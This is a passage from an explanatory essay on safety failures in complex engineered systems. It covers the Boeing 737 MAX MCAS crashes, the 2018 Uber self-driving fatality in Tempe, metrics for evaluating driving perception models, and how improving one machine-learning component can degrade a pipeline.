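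Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The first version acted only at high speed, but flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. After its pilots tried the new version in a simulator, the hazard rating stayed at "major". But a revised hazard assessment that year found that the failure would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The "major" rating therefore depended on every crew understanding the problem within a few seconds.

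Boeing's written safety analysis of the MCAS software covered Revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

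It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. This is correct only if the crew reverses the whole movement every time. At 0.27 degrees a second, a nine-second activation moves the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees. If the pilots reverse only two thirds of each movement, 0.8 degrees remain each time, and after three activations the stabiliser is as far out of position as after one uncorrected activation.

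The fourth row of the table shows another mistake by Boeing. The company analysed the worst combination of sensor failures and assumed that this covered the less serious ones. Because it had already rated the combination as catastrophic, it didn't repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. The assumption was wrong because a less serious failure can be more dangerous if it happens much more often.

Suppose each of the two sensor failures happens once in 100,000 flight hours. If they are independent, both will happen in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit of once in a billion hours for a catastrophe. A single false reading would happen once in 100,000 hours, or about every five weeks in a fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day. Because MCAS could turn one false reading into a crash, that rate would be 10,000 times the limit.

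The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, but a sensor failure now had different consequences. This was easier to miss because the rule for modified aircraft requires manufacturers to reassess the parts they change and any areas those changes affect, but not every interaction across the aircraft. Boeing reused parts of the previous 737's safety analysis, including its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. The panel found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were spread across several documents, and each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed.

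### Who saw which document

The FAA has long let Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. The table shows how the information was divided.

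| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 change to MCAS | Boeing and FAA flight-test staff | FAA certification engineers and staff who approved pilot training |
| The assumptions behind the hazard ratings | Boeing, in internal documents | The FAA, which received a summary |
| The analysis of combined sensor failures | Boeing | The FAA |
| The description of MCAS in the draft crew manual | Boeing, which removed it | Airline pilots |

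The first row comes from the US Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported by Courthouse News, and the others come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The inspector general also described what appears to be the analysis in the third row. According to that analysis, an angle-of-attack sensor failure was potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA was not required to review it.

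AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. FAA officials focused on areas they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

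Boeing's engineers hadn't considered MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The panel disagreed, pointing to important differences between the two versions. It believed that if the FAA had been more involved, Boeing would probably have made the design safer.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The NTSB's summary of the preliminary accident report shows how one broken sensor affected the crew of the second aircraft during its six-minute flight.

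1. Shortly after take-off, the captain's angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the reading on the other side. The captain's column began to shake, which is the warning for a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, and alerts told the crew that the two sides disagreed. A general caution alert also came on.
2. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.
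3. About three seconds later, the captain reversed part of the movement with his trim switches.
4. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. This time he reversed the whole movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first activation.
5. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but neither could their trim switches. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.
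6. Thirty-two seconds before impact, someone used the electric trim twice, very briefly, so the motor must have been on again. MCAS acted five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

With the motor disconnected, pilots have to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this takes more force as the aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. The crew may have restored the power because they couldn't turn the wheel, although the recorded data don't show why they did it.

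The pilots had to work out that a stall warning, two disagreements between instruments and a repeatedly moving stabiliser all came from one broken sensor. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have helped, but it wasn't working on many MAX aircraft. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same kind of fault on two consecutive flights. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, states that engineers had fitted a faulty sensor before the first flight. The captain on that flight cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew landed safely using the trim wheel, but their report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.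 On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes before losing control.

Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew should bear. The Ethiopian authorities named MCAS as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB told them the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that France's investigators also thought the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance. Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash, so the Ethiopian crew was in a different position from the Lion Air crews.

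The crew may well have been able to save the aircraft, as the first Lion Air crew did. But Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots responding correctly almost every time, and only one of these three flights landed safely.

### Changes to the aircraft and the law

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and the worldwide grounding lasted about 20 months. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review. Boeing's new software compares the two sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they disagree significantly. It allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

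The changes were easier to verify than the assumptions about pilots. Senate Commerce Committee investigators reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If it did, those tests are weak evidence of how an unprepared crew would respond.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could set off, not only its direct effect on the controls. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that tell crews which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together. The Joint Authorities panel recommended that the FAA assess how every change to an existing design affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

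In September, the House Transportation Committee (2020) set out a bill to reform certification, and Congress passed a certification law that December. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about functions like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the approval of a critical new design feature. These changes deal with the missing information, but the FAA still needs enough experienced engineers to recognise which information matters.

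### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts have *complex interactions*, affecting one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, so a disturbance spreads fast and leaves little time or slack to stop it. Small failures can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

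Much of Perrow's theory fits the MAX. The angle-of-attack sensor affected the stall warning, the airspeed and altitude displays, and MCAS, so one fault looked like several. The system was also tightly coupled, because MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, and the aircraft was close to the ground. Perrow also warned that safety devices can create new interactions, and Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably.

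But the crashes look avoidable. A single sensor failure set off the dangerous sequence, and Boeing's engineers had already considered such failures. The aircraft also already had a second sensor. Comparing the two adds some complexity, and a fault in either one may now switch MCAS off. But Boeing itself rated the loss of MCAS as only a minor failure, so the comparison replaces a deadly failure with a much milder one.

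One preventable pair of crashes can't refute Perrow's theory about what happens to complex systems over decades. Aviation's overall safety record is a harder test. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Perrow could reply that accidents can be rare and still inevitable, but then his theory gives little guidance on whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

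Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a problem of control, in which people and technology have to keep a system within safe limits. Each controller, whether a pilot, a regulator or a piece of software, acts on a model of the situation and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when a necessary control is missing or a controller acts on a wrong model, even if no component has failed. Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA, is meant to help engineers find inadequate controls and change the design.

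On the MAX, one necessary limit was that the stabiliser should not push the nose down unless the nose was really too high. Several controllers failed to keep the aircraft within it:

- MCAS acted as though the nose was too high, because its only feedback came from a broken sensor.
- The crews received many alerts, but none told them that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. The Lion Air crews had no information about MCAS at all.
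- Many of the FAA's specialists knew only the earlier, milder version of MCAS.
- Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it, according to the House Transportation Committee.

Each of these failures suggests a remedy, so Leveson's account is more useful to a designer than Perrow's. It is also harder to prove wrong, because an investigator can find an inadequate control after almost any accident. Boeing did ask what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, but it got the wrong answer because it trusted its assumptions about the pilots. An engineer who used Leveson's approach but didn't test those assumptions under realistic conditions could have made the same mistake.

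### Known hazards and commercial pressure

A simpler explanation is that Boeing knew enough to prevent the crashes and had commercial reasons not to act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often blame disasters on unforeseeable complexity when the organisations involved already knew about the hazards. According to the paper, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS and rely on the system's success in the military tanker.

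Boeing's own documents described a potentially catastrophic sensor failure and the danger if pilots took more than ten seconds to react. The company wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down new functions. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that House investigators found schedule pressure throughout the programme. The House committee's Republicans called its report partisan, but the Joint Authorities panel independently found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

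Letting a single sensor control such a powerful function was also a fairly ordinary design fault. FAA guidance already described ways to keep one failure from causing a disaster, and Boeing instructed its engineers to try to remove a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it. Engineers could have seen the value of comparing two sensors without predicting the exact sequence of alerts on flight 302.

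Commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. Boeing's engineers knew many of the individual facts, but the documents don't show that anyone had put them together and seen that a sensor failure would set off several alerts, delay the pilots and let MCAS act repeatedly. Pressure helps to explain why nobody repeated the analysis after MCAS became more powerful. That omission was so dangerous because these effects could interact.

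This distinction affects what regulators should do next, because pressure at Boeing alone would give them little reason to examine other manufacturers' aircraft. But FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and the NTSB was concerned that they had used this assumption for other aircraft too. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers check the safety assessments of every other US-certified airliner that relied on the assumption.

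## Self-driving cars: the Tempe crash and the modular driving system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber relied on the employee in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, much as Boeing had relied on pilots, but the employee was looking down towards her phone.

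### The parts and their scores

Engineers usually divide a driving system into four modules. *Lidar*, one of the sensors in the table, measures distance with laser pulses.

| Module | What it does | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects, with their positions and types | How many objects it detects correctly, and how well it keeps track of them |
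| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go | Distance between predicted and actual positions |
| Planning | Chooses the car's path and speed | Distance from a human driver's path, or collisions and progress in simulation |
| Control | Operates the steering, brakes and accelerator | How closely the car follows the planned path |

According to *ALN-P3* (2025), developers traditionally trained and optimised the first three separately. The list of objects is the main interface between perception and the rest of the system.

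Researchers often score object detectors by *mean average precision*, or mAP. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector can raise its recall by reporting doubtful objects, but this usually lowers its precision. Researchers therefore average its precision over different levels of recall, and then over types of object.

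*GraphBEV++* (2026) also uses the *nuScenes Detection Score* (NDS), which includes errors in an object's position, size, direction, speed and attributes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, give a formula that amounts to

NDS = ½(mAP + A),

where A is the average of 1 minus each error, with errors above 1 counted as 1. A detector with an mAP of 0.5 and an average error of 0.4 scores ½(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55.

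### The last six seconds

Uber had installed its system in a Volvo XC90, which was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit street. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
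|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
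| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The prediction software estimated an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no goal for an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never had the few seconds of continuous tracking that would have shown the woman moving steadily across the road.

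Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no preset goal either. The software could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it classed the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s², about 71% of the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second before acting, without alerting the operator. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

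After that second had passed, the software could brake up to its limits if this would prevent the collision. If braking couldn't prevent it, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the crash, because only 1.2 seconds were left and, at 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² from steady driving. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once within both limits would have lowered the impact speed to the low or mid thirties in mph. After the crash, Uber raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, which lets the brakes reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second.

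### Safeguards that depended on one another

Uber had a reason for each of its choices, but each one also needed another part of the system to cover its weakness.

| Choice | What had to work instead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discard earlier positions when the classification changes | Steady classification | The classification kept changing |
| Give pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Continuous tracking of the person as a pedestrian | The software never classified her as one |
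| Wait for one second in an emergency | An attentive operator | The operator was looking down |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber's software and the operator | Neither braked in time |
| Use one operator instead of two | Supervision of the remaining operator | Supervisors rarely checked the videos |

Volvo's factory-fitted system could detect pedestrians and brake automatically. Uber disabled it during automated driving because both companies' radars used the same frequencies, and because there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow when commands conflicted. These were real interface problems, but Uber later solved them by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which command would take priority.

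Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top of the speed range for which Volvo had designed pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track using the same model of car at the same speed. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

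An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent 34% of her time in moving traffic looking down. On the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

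The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for not planning for *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Research in several industries has found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. Better driving software can therefore make the human backup less reliable, which a test of the software alone would not reveal.

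### Uber's safety management

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. Uber then introduced a tablet that made note-taking easier and, to run more cars, gave both jobs to one person, with nobody else in the car to help watch the road.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but staff seldom reviewed the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

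Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Nobody's main job was to check whether too many safeguards relied on one person's attention.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. By taking over when necessary, the operators may have made the software look safer than it was.

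The crash was therefore partly an interaction failure, but Uber could also have found an important defect by testing one module. If engineers had given the prediction software a recording of someone crossing mid-block and changed the classification a few times, they would have seen it lose the person's path. Uber knew that its operators needed to expect such pedestrians, but it didn't design the software to account for them.

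### When a better detection score helps

The harm a detection error causes depends on how the rest of the system handles it. After the crash, Uber changed the prediction software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. With this change, the same classification errors would have done less harm, even though the detector would have scored no higher.

The timing of the errors matters too. Suppose two detectors each misclassify a pedestrian in two of ten frames, the first in frames one and two and the second in frames four and eight. Both are 80% accurate, but the first detector's classification changes once and the second's changes four times. Uber's original software would have discarded the pedestrian's history at each change. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out that detection scores generally ignore how detections in different frames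 relate to each other, while tracking scores mainly measure whether the software matches each object correctly from one frame to the next.

Location also matters. As Philion and colleagues note, a detector that always reports a non-existent car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 metres behind. Only the first is likely to make the car brake. They proposed a score called *planning KL-divergence*, or PKL, that measures how much the detector's mistakes change the plan:

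1. A planning program receives the true list of objects and gives a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next few seconds.
2. The same program receives the detector's list and calculates the probabilities again.
3. PKL adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is zero if the detector makes no mistakes.

For one moment with two options, the difference is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over both options, where p is an option's probability with the true list and q is its probability with the detector's list. Say a pedestrian is ahead, and the planner gives stopping a 90% probability and continuing 10%. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the probabilities don't change, the score is zero.

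The researchers showed people scenes in which PKL and standard scores ranked mistakes differently. People agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This shows that the score matches human judgement, but not that a car will drive more safely if its detector has a better PKL. The method also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the few seconds it covers.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested the link to driving directly. The researchers trained 16 detectors and ran each one as part of a driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator. mAP correlated closely with how well the car drove, and NDS correlated even more closely. The planner-based scores they examined correlated significantly less.

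This is good evidence that ordinary detection scores are useful. A developer who replaces a poor detector with a much better one can usually expect better driving, at least in a system like the one in the study. The result is less reassuring about rare combinations like the one in Tempe, because they have little effect on an average.

Scores designed around driving predicted it less well, possibly because they depend on the planner used to calculate them, which may react differently from the one that drives the car. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that researchers should compare such scores only when they come from the same planner.

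### From recordings to driving

Researchers face a similar problem when they test a complete driving model on recordings. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes two kinds of test. An *open-loop* test compares the model's output with what a human driver did in a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the model controls a real or simulated car, so its mistakes change what the sensors detect next.

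Two driving models can have the same average error in an open-loop test but perform differently on the road. A car will stay close to its lane if the model alternates between pointing it one degree too far left and one degree too far right, but will drift about 1.7 metres for every 100 metres travelled if the model always points it one degree too far left.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA. They compared each model's steering error on recorded data with how often it completed a trip. The standard measure of error, mean squared error, had a correlation of only 0.39 with trip completion, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

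Two of their models had similar errors on recordings. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. In another comparison, a model trained on five hours of driving had a smaller squared error than one trained on 25 hours (0.0005 against 0.0007), but it completed 60% of its trips, while the other completed 76%.

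The correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the researchers used recordings from three cameras instead of one and included examples of the car recovering from disturbances. The first figure was low partly because they left out the half of the models with the largest errors, and correlations are usually weaker within a narrower range. Still, the model with the smallest squared error drove best in only six of 12 comparisons.

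*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on harder routes. It used a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the correlations from both studies. The third measure counts an error only if the predicted direction (left, straight or right) is wrong, and the fourth only if the error is large relative to the correct steering angle.

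| Measure on recorded data | Codevilla and colleagues: completed trips | Aich and colleagues: driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Wrong general direction | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Large relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | – | 0.69 |

For the last measure, which they devised themselves, Aich and colleagues ran each model several times on the same input while randomly switching off parts of its network. If the outputs varied widely, they treated the model as uncertain and gave its error more weight. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained models instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

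The 82 models were all variants of one design, and the researchers optimised how their measure combined several kinds of error, so it might perform worse on other designs. They also tested the idea on a small remote-controlled car. On longer outdoor routes, ordinary unweighted error correlated more strongly with the driving score than their new measure did.

These two studies show that testing a complete driving model on recordings isn't enough. A system-level test also has to let the model's actions affect the road and traffic around it. Both studies tested models that turned sensor data into driving decisions, so they don't show how well a detector's score predicts driving.

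### Training the whole system together

A developer can avoid some of the problems of separate optimisation by training all the modules for the final task, which is one form of *end-to-end* learning. During training, software measures the error in the car's plan, calculates how small changes in every module would reduce it, and adjusts all the modules together. The detector can learn that missing a pedestrian ahead matters more than missing a parked car behind, without an engineer writing a rule.

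UniAD, an influential design from 2023, still has recognisable modules for perception and prediction. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that these modules exchange *queries*, sets of numbers that can carry more information than a list of objects. Uber's planner might have benefited from knowing that an object could be a bicycle or a pedestrian and had been moving sideways for three seconds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as a turning point because it treated perception and prediction as ways to support planning rather than independent goals.

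The first evidence for UniAD came only from open-loop tests, which are a weak guide to driving. Later work has used more realistic measures. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that switching from separate to unified perception and planning raised its score by 2.8 points on a measure that combines collisions, progress and comfort.

This supports joint training, but the measure comes from a simulation in which other road users don't react to the car. Aich and colleagues found that this measure predicted driving performance in their more realistic simulations less well than their own measure did. The comparison also covers only versions of one research system, so it can't show how a jointly trained system would compare with the best modular one.

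Keeping the modules separate makes a system easier to inspect. In Tempe, investigators could read how the software had classified the woman at each moment and what path it had predicted. Uber could then change the specific rules that had failed. In its simulation of the crash, newer software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is better evidence that the company fixed this fault than that the new software was safe in general.

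Separate modules also allow targeted tests. A team can show a detector thousands of pedestrians in the rain without driving a car. Codevilla and colleagues call this approach "extremely fruitful". A single network that turns images directly into steering has no separate detector to test.

Designs like UniAD keep some of this advantage because engineers can still inspect the objects and paths they produce. But the queries also give the planner information that people can't easily read, so a correct-looking list of objects may not explain a bad plan. Developers also have to retest the whole system after changing one module, because the others may have adapted to its errors.

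The research doesn't settle which design drives better. Philion and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an explicit perception stage improved driving. More recently, Aich and colleagues report that deep-learning systems have overtaken modular ones in CARLA's public rankings. The rankings measure driving in a simulator, so they are weaker evidence about rare dangers on real roads.

### What companies use and what crash data can show

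Companies disclose only part of how their systems work, but the leading ones have moved towards joint training. Wayve, a British developer, bases its approach on end-to-end learning. Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end neural network in a version of its driver-assistance software that reached customers in 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixed design in late 2025. It said that it can train the system end to end, but that the system still produces an explicit description of objects and roads, and that a separate layer checks the planned path.

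We can't yet determine from crash records which of these designs is safest. The US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, but the reports don't include the total distance each fleet has driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Even with that figure, a comparison of Waymo and Tesla would reflect many differences besides software. Waymo's taxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras and operate in selected areas, while Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras and does most of its driving under the supervision of a human driver, who may brake in time to prevent a crash that would have revealed a fault.

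Deaths are also too rare to settle the question quickly. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, and developers would probably have changed the software many times by then. Minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but human drivers don't report all of theirs, and a design that prevents scrapes in car parks won't necessarily recognise someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

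## Machine-learning pipelines: better components, worse results

Many AI systems, including most driving systems, pass data through a series of machine-learned models. If engineers train the second model on the first one's output, it adapts to the first one's particular mistakes. Replacing the first model with a more accurate one can then make the final result worse.

Suppose a postal company uses one model to read handwritten postcodes and another to choose a delivery depot from the postcode and the rest of the address. The first model misreads 10% of postcodes, mostly by confusing 1 with 7. The depot model's training data included thousands of these mistakes, and it corrects 80% of them by using the street name. The company then replaces the first model with one that misreads only 6% of postcodes, usually by swapping two neighbouring digits. This mistake was rare in the depot model's training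 data, and the depot model corrects only 10% of the new errors.

| Per 1,000 letters | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Misread postcodes | 100 | 60 |
| Repaired by the depot model | 80 | 6 |
| Sent to the wrong depot | 20 (2%) | 54 (5.4%) |

The new reader makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the number of misdirected letters nearly triples. If the reader's error rate is e and the depot model repairs a share r of the errors, the final error rate is e(1 − r). With the new reader, the depot model has to repair two thirds of the errors to match the old result. Retraining it on the new reader's output might make this possible. If it then repaired 70% of the errors, only 18 letters in 1,000 would be misdirected.

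In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called it *entanglement* and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one input to a learned model changes, the best way to use all the other inputs may change too. For example, if an input has always been slightly miscalibrated, the model has probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the input without warning can harm the model's performance.

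They also described *correction cascades*, in which engineers train a small model to correct an existing one for a slightly different task, then another to correct the correction. Eventually, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. The engineers who improve a model may not know who depends on it, because other teams can start using its output without telling them. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old output until everyone has tested the new one, but the copy gradually goes out of date.

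The paper draws on the engineers' experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. "Everything" is also an exaggeration if it means that every change matters, because some links are weak enough to ignore, as in Simon's building. However, the interface between two learned models usually specifies only the format of the data, which both postcode readers get right, and not the pattern of errors, so engineers can't use it to identify the weak links.

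### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the later model doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes one model better by its own test but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model. They divide the possible causes into four kinds of error.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
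|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | The new output lacks information the later model needs | An image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, so a later model can't identify breeds | Train the first model for what the later one needs |
| Downstream approximation | The later model is too simple to use the better output | A model that can only draw straight boundaries now needs a curved one | Use a more flexible model |
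| Downstream estimation | The later model has too few training examples | Six examples were enough for the old pattern but not for the new one | Collect more examples |
| Compatibility | The new model no longer complements another model | Two spam filters start to catch the same messages | Choose the two models together |

To illustrate the last cause, suppose one spam filter catches 70 of 100 spam messages and another catches 60, including the 30 that the first one misses. Neither raises false alarms, so a final model that blocks anything either filter flags will stop all 100. An engineer then replaces the weaker filter with one that catches the same 70 as the other filter. The new filter is better than the one it replaced, but the system now misses 30 messages. Retraining the final model can't fix this, because neither filter gives it any sign that those messages are spam.

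Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The first model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts from one picture to the other. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can calculate distances from these shifts. Later models use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians.

The researchers trained one version of the first model to minimise errors in distance and a new version to minimise errors in the shift. The average error in the shift was 1.21 for the new version, compared with 1.28 for the other. They then retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision out of 100, including their results with perfect measurements.

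| Detector | Old version | New version | Perfect measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection probably got worse because the first model's score measured errors in pixels rather than metres. If a pair of cameras is set up so that the distance in metres is 400 divided by the shift in pixels between their images, a car 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and one 40 metres away shifts by 10. When the model's estimate of the shift is one pixel too low, the nearer car appears about 0.3 metres too far away and the farther one 4.4 metres too far. Both errors count equally in the score. The new version was more accurate up to 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

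The pedestrian result had a different cause. The researchers trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances but scored them only on those within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. The noisier data on distant people seems to have made it harder for Point-RCNN to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new version helped both, raising Point-RCNN from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet from 44.1 to 46.1. Even so, Point-RCNN only about matched the 34.4 it had scored with the old version and the full training data.

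Both detectors got worse at detecting cars, but the drops are small and the published scores have no margins of error. The new version was "better" only by the measure the researchers chose, and a team that scored it on distance might never have installed it. Perfect measurements raised every score by a wide margin, so a large enough improvement in the first model would still help.

### Repairing an image-captioning system

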